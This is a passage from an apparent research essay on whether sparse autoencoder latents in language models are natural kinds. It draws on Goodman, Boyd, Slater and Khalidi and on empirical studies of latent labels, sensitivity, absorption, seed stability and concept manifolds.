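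Some newer tools don't use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. They support the descriptions with results from audits and checks by other methods, without having to claim anything about which units the network contains.

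*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge methods by whether they beat simpler baselines, the methods they keep may not produce understanding. It adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model may report content the network never represented.

Instrumentalists agree with sceptics that accurate reconstructions and readable labels don't reveal a network's units, and with realists that some latents make successful predictions. They have to explain why a latent that worked on old inputs should work on new ones. Van Fraassen answered the same question about science by arguing that scientists discard competing theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the remaining ones succeed. Similarly, with millions of latents to choose from, researchers will certainly find some that have predicted well. But this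 selection explains only why the latents they keep have worked so far, not why they should work on new inputs.

If a latent's track record depends on regularities in one body of text, it should fail when the text changes. The latent for French loan words failed this way when it fired all over French text, so an instrumentalist has nothing further to explain. The Golden Gate latent is harder for an instrumentalist to explain, because it fired on pictures of the bridge even though its SAE was trained only on text. The instrumentalist would have to say that the network represents the bridge in partly the same way in text and in pictures, which is a claim about the network's insides. Accepting that claim doesn't require full realism about the latent, since a broader latent for famous landmarks might respond to the same pictures for the same reason.

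## What makes a natural kind, and whether a feature can be one

The instrumentalist has difficulty explaining why a latent that worked on old inputs should work on new ones. This is one case of a general problem about learning from experience. Two groupings can both fit everything seen so far even though only one supports predictions about unseen cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented colour word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two statements imply different colours for emeralds first dug up in 2050.

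It is hard to say exactly what is wrong with "grue". It seems artificial because its definition combines two colours with a date, but "green" would seem artificial for the same reason to people who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen". "Bleen" covers blue things examined before 2050 and green things not examined before then, so these people would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own answer was that people have long used "green", but not "grue", to make successful predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that induction requires some way to tell projectible predicates, which carry over to new cases, from the rest.

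Labels for latents have rivals that fit the same evidence, just as "green" has "grue". Dorrell studied a latent that fits the label "French loan words" on English web pages. On those pages, it fits "French loan words on English pages, and much ordinary French elsewhere" equally well, and this clumsier description turned out to be the right one. Choosing the more natural label would have been a mistake, because what sounds natural to a person need not match how a latent divides text.

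A theory of natural kinds explains the difference by properties of the things themselves. Emeralds share a crystal structure and contain traces of chromium or vanadium that make them green. Neither the structure nor the traces depend on when someone first examines the stone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), philosophers often appeal to such kinds to justify scientific inferences. They disagree about what makes a grouping a natural kind.

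### From essences to property clusters

The older answer, essentialism, is that the members of a kind share an essence. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters* quotes a definition of an essence as a set of intrinsic properties, each necessary for membership and together sufficient. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, and no other atom does. An essence also explains why a kind's other properties occur together. The number of protons in an atom determines how its electrons are arranged, which gives gold its colour, its resistance to corrosion and its melting point.

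As Brigandt explains in *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, no feature of an organism's body or genes can define its species, because other members may lack it or evolve something different. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Yet a zoologist who has studied a few tigers can predict a great deal about the next one, so the grouping is not arbitrary. Serpico and Guala (2025) report in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* that philosophers of science have largely abandoned essentialism, partly because even some chemical substances seem to lack a suitable essence. The most prominent replacement is the philosopher Richard Boyd's proposal that kinds are clusters of properties.

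Boyd's theory has two core conditions:

1. There is a family of properties that cluster in nature, meaning that they occur together in an important number of cases, although nothing in logic or in the meanings of words forces them to.
2. Something keeps them together. Either the presence of some of the properties tends to favour the presence of the others, or an underlying mechanism tends to maintain them, or both.

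Boyd called this homeostasis, after the processes that keep an animal's body temperature steady. His original statement has nine more clauses, including that the clustering must have important effects, that a member can lack some of the properties, and that some borderline cases may have no correct answer.

Boyd listed several mechanisms that keep a species' properties together, such as a tiger's stripes, teeth and hunting habits. Members of a population exchange genes with one another but not with other species, and they face similar selection pressures. Many of their genes work well only in combination, and the way an embryo develops limits how much descendants can vary. No single property is essential to being a tiger, but seeing a few is a good reason to expect the rest.

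### Boundaries, stability and causes

Craver (2009) objects in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that people's interests partly determine where a mechanism's boundaries lie. He finds that convention plays a part in three decisions: which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Two researchers who consult different mechanisms may group the same cases differently without either describing anything wrongly.

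Craver also sees a threat of circularity, which Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, illustrates with liver cells. Liver cells in two people belong to one kind because the same type of mechanism keeps their properties together. But explaining what makes those two mechanisms the same type requires a theory of kinds, which Boyd set out to provide.

Slater keeps the cluster and drops the mechanism. He argues that a mechanism isn't enough, because it may be unreliable. A thermostat, for example, can't keep a room at a steady temperature if bad wiring cuts its power. A mechanism isn't always necessary either. Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look so similar that biologists first thought they were physically identical, yet they don't interbreed. They inherited their shared properties from a common ancestor, and little has happened since to separate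 those properties. Slater borrows Francis Crick's phrase "frozen accidents" for such cases.

What matters for Slater is that some of a kind's properties reliably indicate the others, which he calls cliquish stability. If five friends usually go about together, anyone who spots Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can bet that Sarah and Tim are there too. In symbols, let [φ]x mean that x has a good many of the properties in a cluster, and let [φ₁]x, [φ₂]x and so on mean that x has particular selections of them. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for every x and for many such selections,

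■(([φ₁]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ ([φ₂]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ …)

The arrow means "makes it probable that". The square means that these connections would still hold if circumstances were different, which rules out coincidences. For example, fifty reds in a row on a fair roulette wheel are no reason to expect red on the next spin. The definition doesn't require a member to keep its properties, just as the friends may leave the mall a minute later. How high the probability must be depends on the science that uses the kind.

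In *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, Khalidi (2015) describes a kind as a hierarchy in which a few core properties cause the others through recurring processes. The effect of changing a property therefore depends on its place in the hierarchy. Altering the number of protons in a gold atom would change its colour, but painting a gold ring would not change its protons.

### A latent as a property cluster

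Applying these accounts to an SAE requires deciding what the members of the kind would be. These are the individual token occurrences at which the network's activation is strong along the latent's direction. They are not the latents themselves, since a dictionary may have only one Golden Gate latent.

| | A species | A candidate feature |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Individual animals | Tokens at which the activation is strong along one direction |
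| Properties that should occur together | Body form, behaviour, genes | A certain sort of input, strength along the direction, and a characteristic effect on later layers and the output |
| Sign that the cluster is stable | The properties recur across generations and habitats | The properties stay together under paraphrase and translation |
| What might keep them together | Interbreeding, shared selection pressures, limits on development | The weights that write and read the direction, which training keeps matched |

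The Golden Gate latent has much of this cluster. The same subject triggered it in different languages and in pictures, and someone who knew only its triggers could have guessed its effects. Tests across languages matter because properties can occur together once without being stable. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) treats general intelligence in machines as a property cluster too, and for the same reason he wants evaluators to check whether a system's abilities persist when conditions change.

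The mechanism is easiest to see during training. Suppose the earlier layers write a signal of strength 5 along one direction, and a later layer reads along the same direction and receives 5. If a training step tilted the written direction by 60 degrees, the later layer would receive only 2.5. Predictions on text about bridges would get worse, and further training steps would tend to bring the two directions back into line. This is almost literally homeostasis. Training maintains the match between the two directions, not the directions themselves. If both turned together, the later layer would still receive 5 and nothing would push them back.

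The correction ends when training does. A finished model's weights stay fixed, so its features resemble Slater's frozen accidents more than a working thermostat. This doesn't undermine predictions about the same model on new text. But if a company trained the model further on data that never mentioned bridges, little would keep the parts that write the bridge feature matched to the parts that read it.

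Khalidi's account suits networks well because a network's layers form a chain of causes. In the *MicroLens* version of the Dallas experiment, for example, the copies of the state at the city's token and at the final token carried the same information, but only the copy at the city's token affected the answer. Only that copy therefore has the causal role that Khalidi's account requires.

Craver's objection applies here too, because thousands of weights may each contribute a little to a direction, and someone has to decide how small a contribution still belongs to the mechanism. The number of kinds can also depend on whether researchers look at the weights that write to the direction or the weights that read from it. A network might recognise the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz through separate weights, while its later layers respond to both by making words about San Francisco more likely.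 Researchers would then count two kinds if they looked at the writing weights, but only one if they looked at the reading weights. A pluralist such as Dupré would accept both answers. Many other groupings would still be wrong, since the weights determine which inputs have which effects, whatever the researcher's interests.

### Clusters that come only from the data

Properties can also occur together because of the text rather than anything in the network. Suppose nearly all the scientific passages in an SAE's training data are cheerful. A single latent might then cover both science and cheerfulness. Every passage where it fired would support the label "cheerful science", even if the network handled topic and tone separately. Boyd's first condition would hold in the data, but the second would fail because nothing in the network would keep the two properties together. They would occur separately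 in gloomy research papers and cheerful novels.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, created nearly this situation. They generated 382,884 sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then trained SAEs on selections in which two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, were increasingly correlated. The language model stayed the same throughout, so any change in the latents came from the SAEs' training data. Most methods became worse at tracking the separate concepts once the correlation passed 0.5, and so did simple classifiers trained on the correct answers. One design, which learns from differences between pairs of sentences, held steady until the correlation was perfect.

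The researchers also tested whether a latent affects only the concept it responds to. Most latents responded to only one concept, but strengthening the latent with the largest estimated effect on a concept usually shifted unrelated concepts too. In most conditions, the intended change was on average a quarter to a third as large as the sum of the unintended changes. The pattern was much the same whether the correlation in the SAE's data was low or high, so that correlation can't be the main cause. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the latents that best detected a concept in the input were not the ones that best controlled it in the output.

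This is a worse failing in a kind than a mistaken label, because predictions about steering depend on the link between what triggers a feature and what effects it has. But the sentences came from templates and covered only four concepts. The researchers also set each latent to five times its maximum in the training data, and a network may respond oddly to activations so far outside its normal range.

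### Bridges and states that represent bridges

A label such as "bridge" can refer to a kind of thing in the world or to a kind of state in a network, and either kind can exist without the other. Gold is a natural kind if anything is, but a network might have separate variables for gold jewellery, gold medals and the price of gold, and none for the metal. Dragons don't exist, but a network might have a unit for them. The dispute over features is about the network's states, so it doesn't depend on whether bridges are a natural kind or just things that people build for similar purposes.

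Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, says that part of a model represents a human concept if it is active when the input contains instances of the concept, and if removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's role in the prediction. A part that represents addition, for example, is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network can no longer solve common addition problems. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use, such as image textures that help predict what an image shows. A unit for such a texture would not represent a human concept, but it could still be a kind in the network.

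Evidence against a latent can therefore mean that its label misdescribes a real unit, that the SAE drew a real unit's boundary in the wrong place, or that the network has no such unit.

### What latents miss

A label based on the passages where a latent fires gives no information about similar passages where it doesn't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes a way to find them. For each latent, the researchers collected 15 snippets of text on which it fired, gave them to a language model, and asked for ten new texts of the same sort. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. The language model isn't given a label for the latent, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

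Most latents did well. In dictionaries of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.87. But some latents that looked easy to interpret scored badly. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Raters then compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a latent with that latent's real examples, without knowing which texts had failed. They called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine further examples.

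The averages exclude rare latents and those that often stopped firing on shortened text, which together made up 79% of the sample from the largest dictionaries.

A low sensitivity score is evidence that the latent is a poor detector of whatever people see in its examples. Whether it is also evidence against the latent matching a natural kind in the network depends on how the network processes the missed texts, which the score doesn't measure. If the network processes them the same way as the texts where the latent fires, the latent covers only part of a larger unit. If it processes them differently, the latent may track a real distinction that the raters couldn't see.

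The effect of dictionary size suggests that the first is common. Dictionaries of 65,000 latents had an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94, higher than that of larger ones, and smaller dictionaries also did better in all seven SAE designs the researchers compared. Training a larger dictionary on a network doesn't change the network, so the extra gaps probably come at least partly from how the SAE divides the activations. A larger dictionary may also pick up finer distinctions that are harder to see.

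Absorption is one known cause of such gaps. The latent for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short", and a latent for mathematics may not fire on algebra, because a narrower latent fires instead. The broader property can still be present in the activation, as in the earlier example of dogs and labradors. A labrador produced the activation (1, 1), and the dog latent's direction was (1, 0). The activation's strength along that direction is 1, the same as for any other dog, although the SAE's code has a zero for the dog latent. Measuring strength along the direction, instead of checking whether the latent fires, would therefore find every labrador.

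Absorption is therefore a reason to doubt the latent's pattern of firing, but not the kind. The label "starts with S" may correctly describe the direction but not when the latent fires. This assumes that the network represents the first letter of "short" as it does for other words that start with S. A model that can name the word's first letter must store that information somewhere, but not necessarily along the same direction for every word.

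### Coffee and coffins

The latents examined in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) give mixed results on the cluster test. The paper studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using published SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. One latent in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved much as a natural kind should. It fired on a passage about a café in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita, and suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about breakfast in Sweden. The latent missed some specialist words, such as "ristretto" and "crema", but Boyd's theory allows for imperfect clusters.

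A latent in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", but it fires on the token "coff" and therefore also on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another latent, in layer 18, has a label about Morocco but fires on "mor" in words like "morsel" and "morals", and steering with it affects those words too. Ronge and colleagues argue that such latents refer to strings of letters rather than concepts, which undermines the claim that SAEs extract features similar to human concepts.

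These findings are evidence against the labels, but not against there being a natural kind in the network. The "coff" latent's triggers and effects match, so someone who knew that it fires on "coffin" could have predicted what suppressing it would do. It is a reasonable candidate for a real unit, even though it concerns spelling and doesn't correspond to any kind of thing in the world. Something similar may be true of a latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", whose triggers are coherent but badly described by the label. It doesn't fire on the word "coffee" by itself, but it fires on what follows "cup of" or "drank", including "cup of poison".

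Other cases are harder to classify. A latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fires when "exposure" refers to a camera setting. Suppressing it removed the word from a sentence about photography, which suggests that the latent represents the word itself. But suppressing it also reduced the discussion of protective glasses in advice about chemical experiments, although the original advice, as printed, didn't use the word. With only one prompt of each kind, we can't tell whether the latent mixes a word with one of its meanings or the strong suppression changed the advice for an unrelated reason.

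The effects of a latent in layer 16, labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms", depended on how much the researchers strengthened it. A small increase changed the favourite sport the model named from baseball to soccer, with no mention of tennis. Doubling the increase made it name tennis and then write a paragraph on various other sports. The latent might stand for sport more generally, or its label might be right and the steering imprecise.

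A few latents are unlikely to be kinds under any label. One with a label about climate change fires on more than 96% of all tokens, so the fact that it fires on a token predicts almost nothing about that token. How strongly it fires might still carry information.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to warn against generalising from successes, so the examples don't show how common each problem is. They also found more abstract latents that worked well, including one for regret and sadness that made the model write mournfully about summer.

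Near-duplicates raise a different problem. Five latents in layer 18 have labels about coffee or cafés. The researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee. If the labels marked real divisions, each latent should have responded to the words chosen for its label more strongly than the other four latents, but only two of the five did. This is evidence against the labels, because the researchers chose the words to fit them.

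Whether there are really five units is a question of lumping and splitting, like those Craver raised. The five latents had different effects when the researchers steered with them, which might justify counting them as separate units even though their triggers do not. The network might instead have one broad unit for coffee, which this SAE happened to divide into five and another SAE trained on the same activations would divide differently.

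## Whether the same features return when the tool is retrained

The five coffee latents in Llama 3.1 8B came from a single SAE. If the network has five units for coffee, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find the same five. Researchers test such predictions by retraining an SAE with a different seed, size or training text while keeping the network fixed. Any difference between the resulting dictionaries must then come from the tool or its data.

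### Deciding when two latents match

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so number 12 in one run is unrelated to number 12 in the next. To compare runs, researchers usually calculate the cosine similarity between the latents' directions. For directions of length one, this is the sum of the products of their entries. It is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles, and 0.6 for (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). In many studies, two latents count as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7, which means the angle between them is at most about 45 degrees.

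A similarity threshold of 0.7 rules out most coincidences. An activation in GPT-2 has 768 entries, and among 16,384 random directions, the closest to any given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14. But a match at 0.7 is still loose, because directions 45 degrees apart can have quite different effects when researchers use them to steer the model.

Researchers also need a rule for pairing latents across runs. Suppose one run has two coffee latents and another has one. Nearest matching allows both to be paired with the single latent, while one-to-one matching allows only one of them and pairs the other with a less similar latent. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. The choice of rule often matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*,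 tried both rules on the same SAEs and got almost identical sets of matches. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proposes a more flexible comparison, in which one latent can be divided among several partners according to the activation they share. This suits cases where a latent in one dictionary corresponds to several in another.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the latents were shared.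 For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any other. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a readable label doesn't guarantee that a latent will return. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicted when the latent fired. The latent paired with it in the other run, with a similarity of about 0.1, fired on groups of letters inside longer words.

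Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Their result clearly shows that one run doesn't give a complete list, but it is weaker evidence that the latents aren't real features, since two incomplete dictionaries can differ without either being wrong.

Dictionaries that closely match the true features can also differ from run to run. Song and colleagues, in *Position*, built artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. The learned directions had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but only 0.77 with those from other runs. Because there were twice as many latents as features, several latents could match the same feature, and different runs produced different sets of directions. When the researchers gave an SAE 80 latents for 800 features, similarity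 fell to 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs. Researchers can't tell which of these cases applies to a real language model.

Song and colleagues nevertheless want the field to prioritize consistency and report it alongside reconstruction error. If the next run returns different latents, researchers have to label them all again, and any circuit built from the old ones is hard to check. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is good enough for exploration, but argue that claims about causes or safety need a measured level of stability.

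Their tests on Pythia-160M also show that latents for things that rarely happen are among the least likely to return, which an overall average hides. The rarest latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes a canonical set of units as unique, complete and atomic. Atomic means that no unit in the set can be broken down into others. Retraining with different random seeds mainly tests uniqueness. The paper examines completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, mostly for GPT-2.

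The researchers tested completeness by stitching, which moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction changes. When they added latents from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768, those without a close counterpart usually reduced the error, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Latents with a close counterpart usually increased the error because they duplicated information already in the reconstruction. Replacing the counterparts with these latents avoided the duplication. By adding the first kind and swapping in the second, the researchers converted a dictionary of 768 latents in stages into one of 12,288, and on average the reconstruction improved throughout.

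Larger dictionaries add new latents and also redivide what smaller ones already covered. A realist can easily accept the additions, since a small dictionary has to leave something out. The redivision is harder to interpret. Sometimes one latent in the smaller dictionary split into several narrower ones, but some latents in the larger dictionary each resembled several in the smaller one, as a latent for red circles would resemble both "red" and "circle".

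To find out whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE that receives the directions of another SAE's latents instead of a network's activations. They used one with 2,304 meta-latents to break down 49,152 latents into an average of four meta-latents each. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby included meta-latents for sport, words starting with R, and Ireland. When a language model was given only the labels of a latent's meta-latents, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

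This shows that many latents have understandable parts, but not that the network builds its representation of Einstein from them. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest might include whatever is specific to Einstein. Related concepts also tend to have similar directions, so even a network with a dedicated unit for Einstein would probably place it near its units for scientists and Germany. A meta-SAE could then describe it as a sum of them. An intervention would be more informative. If removing the German part stopped the model from producing Einstein's birthplace but not his profession, that would be evidence that the network uses the parts separately.

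Splitting can also be an improvement. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in a dictionary of 4,096 that fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the robots in the *Transformers* films. In their dictionary of 131,072, the three had separate latents. The larger dictionary had separated a mixture, but in the red circle example it would have created one. We can't tell from a split alone which version of a latent, if any, is the network's own.

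### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Comparing two runs shows only whether a latent returned once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 top-k SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, with the same data and different seeds. Each had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could fire on a token. They took one run as the reference and, for each of its latents, counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. A latent with a match in 57 of them, for example, has an estimated reappearance probability of 57/95, or 0.6.

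The average was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they returned in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. The rest were in between. The average is much higher than the 42% for Pythia-160M, but that study used another model, twice as many latents and a stricter definition of a match. More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

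To compare how much stable and unstable latents contribute, the researchers set some latents to zero, put the resulting reconstruction into GPT-2 and checked its predictions. Unstable latents fire less than half as often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Even so, removing the stable latents did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions. Many unstable latents had labels about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones more often had labels about phrases or meanings, such as "no longer" and related expressions. These results support the realist view, because the latents most likely to return also have the most effect on the model's predictions.

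That pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers several models in which a single direction accounts for at least 93% of the variance in the activations. With top-k SAEs and two other designs, the 50 most important latents in these models were 7 to 53 percentage points less likely to recur than the dictionary as a whole. The training objective may be the cause. With a fourth design, adding a penalty on how strongly latents fire raised the share of important latents that recurred on GPT-2 from 11% to 98%, while reconstruction improved slightly. The original 11% was therefore no reason to think that GPT-2 lacks stable features.

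Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the subspaces that the unstable latents span in different runs. The subspace spanned by a group of directions is the set of all points you can reach by adding multiples of them, so two directions that aren't on the same line span a plane. Individual unstable latents rarely came back, but the subspace they spanned in one run was a good approximation to the subspace in another.

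This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the subspaces were large. Their effective size was about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain about 59% of the squared length of an average direction. A second test shows more convincingly that unstable latents tend to come from a particular region, though a large one. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents in one run from their directions alone, and it did almost as well on other runs. Its F1 score was around 0.7, whereas calling every latent unstable would score roughly 0.2.

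A toy model shows how this could happen. The researchers generated data in 32 dimensions from 100 features. Eighty had directions spread across the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but the subspace that the SAEs learned for them recurred more than chance would predict. The researchers say this is one possible cause of instability and may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

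### Twelve months on a circle

SAEs trained from different seeds can also learn different features when a concept isn't a single direction. Suppose a network represents the twelve months as evenly spaced points on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and an SAE has three latents to represent them. Latent activations can't be negative, but three directions spaced evenly around the circle are enough to reconstruct every point.

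One run might place its three latents at January, May and September. It rebuilds January by activating the January latent at 1. March lies midway between January and May, so the run rebuilds it by activating both of their latents at 1. Another run might place its latents at March, July and November, and then it needs one latent for March and two for January. Both dictionaries rebuild all twelve months exactly. In each, three months need a total activation of 1, six need about 1.73, and three need 2, so the sparsity penalty is also the same.

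The latents from the two runs span exactly the same plane, but the runs would seem to have found different things. One latent in the first run fires from October to April, while one in the second fires from April to October. The closest latents in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, which gives a similarity of 0.5, so none would count as a match.

An evenly filled circle has no single best position for the dictionary, unlike the pentagon described earlier, where most activations lay on five separate rays. Without a sparsity requirement, no shape has a single best position. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) includes a short proof that if an autoencoder has perpendicular directions and no threshold, rotating them within the subspace they span changes the values of individual latents but leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

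Real networks seem to contain curved arrangements. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found them in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, colours, temperatures and years. They checked that these shapes, which they call manifolds, were more than a product of the plotting method. When they moved an activation gradually along the curve, for instance from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's output also changed smoothly.

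An SAE could represent such a shape with a small group of latents that act together as coordinates, or give each stretch of the curve its own latent. The tested SAEs did something in between, with many partly redundant latents covering overlapping stretches. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others tracked the decade. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature curve, and another for extreme heat fires at the other. Each label may be accurate, but a reader couldn't learn from either one that the network has a single variable for temperature.

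Bhalla and colleagues argue that training runs with different seeds find different features because a curve can be divided in several equally valid ways. The example of the months shows that this can happen, but it is unclear how much of the difference between runs it explains. Many of the unstable latents in GPT-2 concerned fragments of spelling, which don't obviously lie on a circle or scale. Those latents may be more like the 20 features crowded into one plane.

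The same research found that cosine similarity, the usual way of matching latents, failed to group latents from the same curve, because those that cover different parts of it can point in very different directions. Statistics on which latents tend to fire together and which tend not to worked much better. They identified known curves and a group that nobody had been looking for, concerned with measurement error and imprecision in science. A seed study that compares directions one at a time would miss agreement between groups of latents.

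### What recurs may be the region

Latitude and longitude are a similar case. The Earth's rotation fixes the poles and the equator, so any civilisation that mapped the planet could find them, but the line of zero longitude runs through Greenwich only by agreement. The Earth's surface is still real, and maps that use another zero line aren't wrong.

Latents, like the lines on a globe, may be a mixture of real features and arbitrary choices. A latent that returns in nearly all of 96 runs resembles the equator, at least in that it hardly depends on the seed. The January latent resembles the Greenwich line, because the plane of the months belongs to the network but the choice of January as a starting point doesn't. Someone can therefore think the plane is real without thinking that any latent in it is. Barez and colleagues describe a similar general pattern, in which often fewer than half of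 the latents survive a change of seed, but broader groups with related meanings may be more consistent.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports a similar result for a different type of autoencoder. Those that were identical except for their sparsity penalty shared only 15% to 50% of individual latents, but those with similar levels of sparsity shared more than 90% of the subspace as a whole.

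Whether two dictionaries agree therefore depends on how strict the test is. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about whole models. Two models can represent the same inputs as close neighbours but at different distances, so studies that use different tests can reach opposite conclusions about the same pair.

Moving from directions to regions weakens the realist's evidence, because the larger a region is, the less its recurrence shows. Even the whole activation space would recur in every run. The claim that the months occupy a plane is specific, particularly if changing an activation within that plane changes the month and little else. A region that takes up more than half of GPT-2's dimensions is too big to be a unit in this report's sense, even if it recurs every time.

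### Repeatable errors

Consistency across seeds rules out the random start as a source of error, but any mistake built into the method will recur along with the real findings. For example, principal component analysis, an older technique that finds the directions along which data vary most, has no random start and normally returns the same directions every time, whether or not the network uses them.

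The training setup can also create agreement between SAEs. One study of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models found that latents in neighbouring layers matched well. Paulo and Belrose later learned that Google DeepMind had started all of these SAEs from the same seed, so the match probably depended in part on that.

Feature absorption is a more serious example, because the standard loss encourages it whatever the seed. The standard design was the most stable one that Gerasimov and colleagues tested. At a similar sparsity to the main top-k SAEs, 81% of its latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable, although it explained 83% of the variance and the top-k SAEs explained 89%. Choosing an SAE for its consistency alone could therefore mean choosing one with a known, systematic distortion. Song and colleagues instead ranked top-k above the standard design, partly because they averaged over the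 whole dictionary, and their standard SAEs had many rarely active latents that agreed poorly between runs.

Changing the training text as well as the seed is a harder test, because it removes another possible source of shared error. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary had a match in another. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Similar text alone would probably not produce that much agreement between the SAEs. But all the SAEs were top-k, so they could still share errors caused by that design.

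## Whether the usual tests can tell a real feature from a random one

A null control can sometimes reveal an error built into the design of an SAE, which agreement between runs can't do. In a null control, researchers apply the same procedure to something that contains nothing to find and check whether it still produces a finding.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous 2009 null control, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 spots contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about 50 will pass.

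How strongly a pass suggests that a feature is real depends on how often random directions also pass. Suppose a researcher thinks a latent has a 50% chance of being a real feature, and real features pass a certain test 90% of the time. A pass should raise the researcher's confidence to 90% if random directions pass 10% of the time, but only to 51% if they pass 87% of the time. In the second case, a failure would lower it only to about 43%.

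Analyses of neural networks can produce misleading results like the one from the dead salmon. The same paper reports an experiment on a BERT with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could distinguish positive from negative reviews better than chance. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words in each sentence.

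### Four measures of a dictionary

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers mostly judge SAEs by four indirect measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstructions reproduce. It is 1 when the reconstructions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average activation. The automated interpretability score is how often a language model, given only a latent's label, correctly predicts whether the latent fires on a passage, compared with the 50% it would get by guessing.

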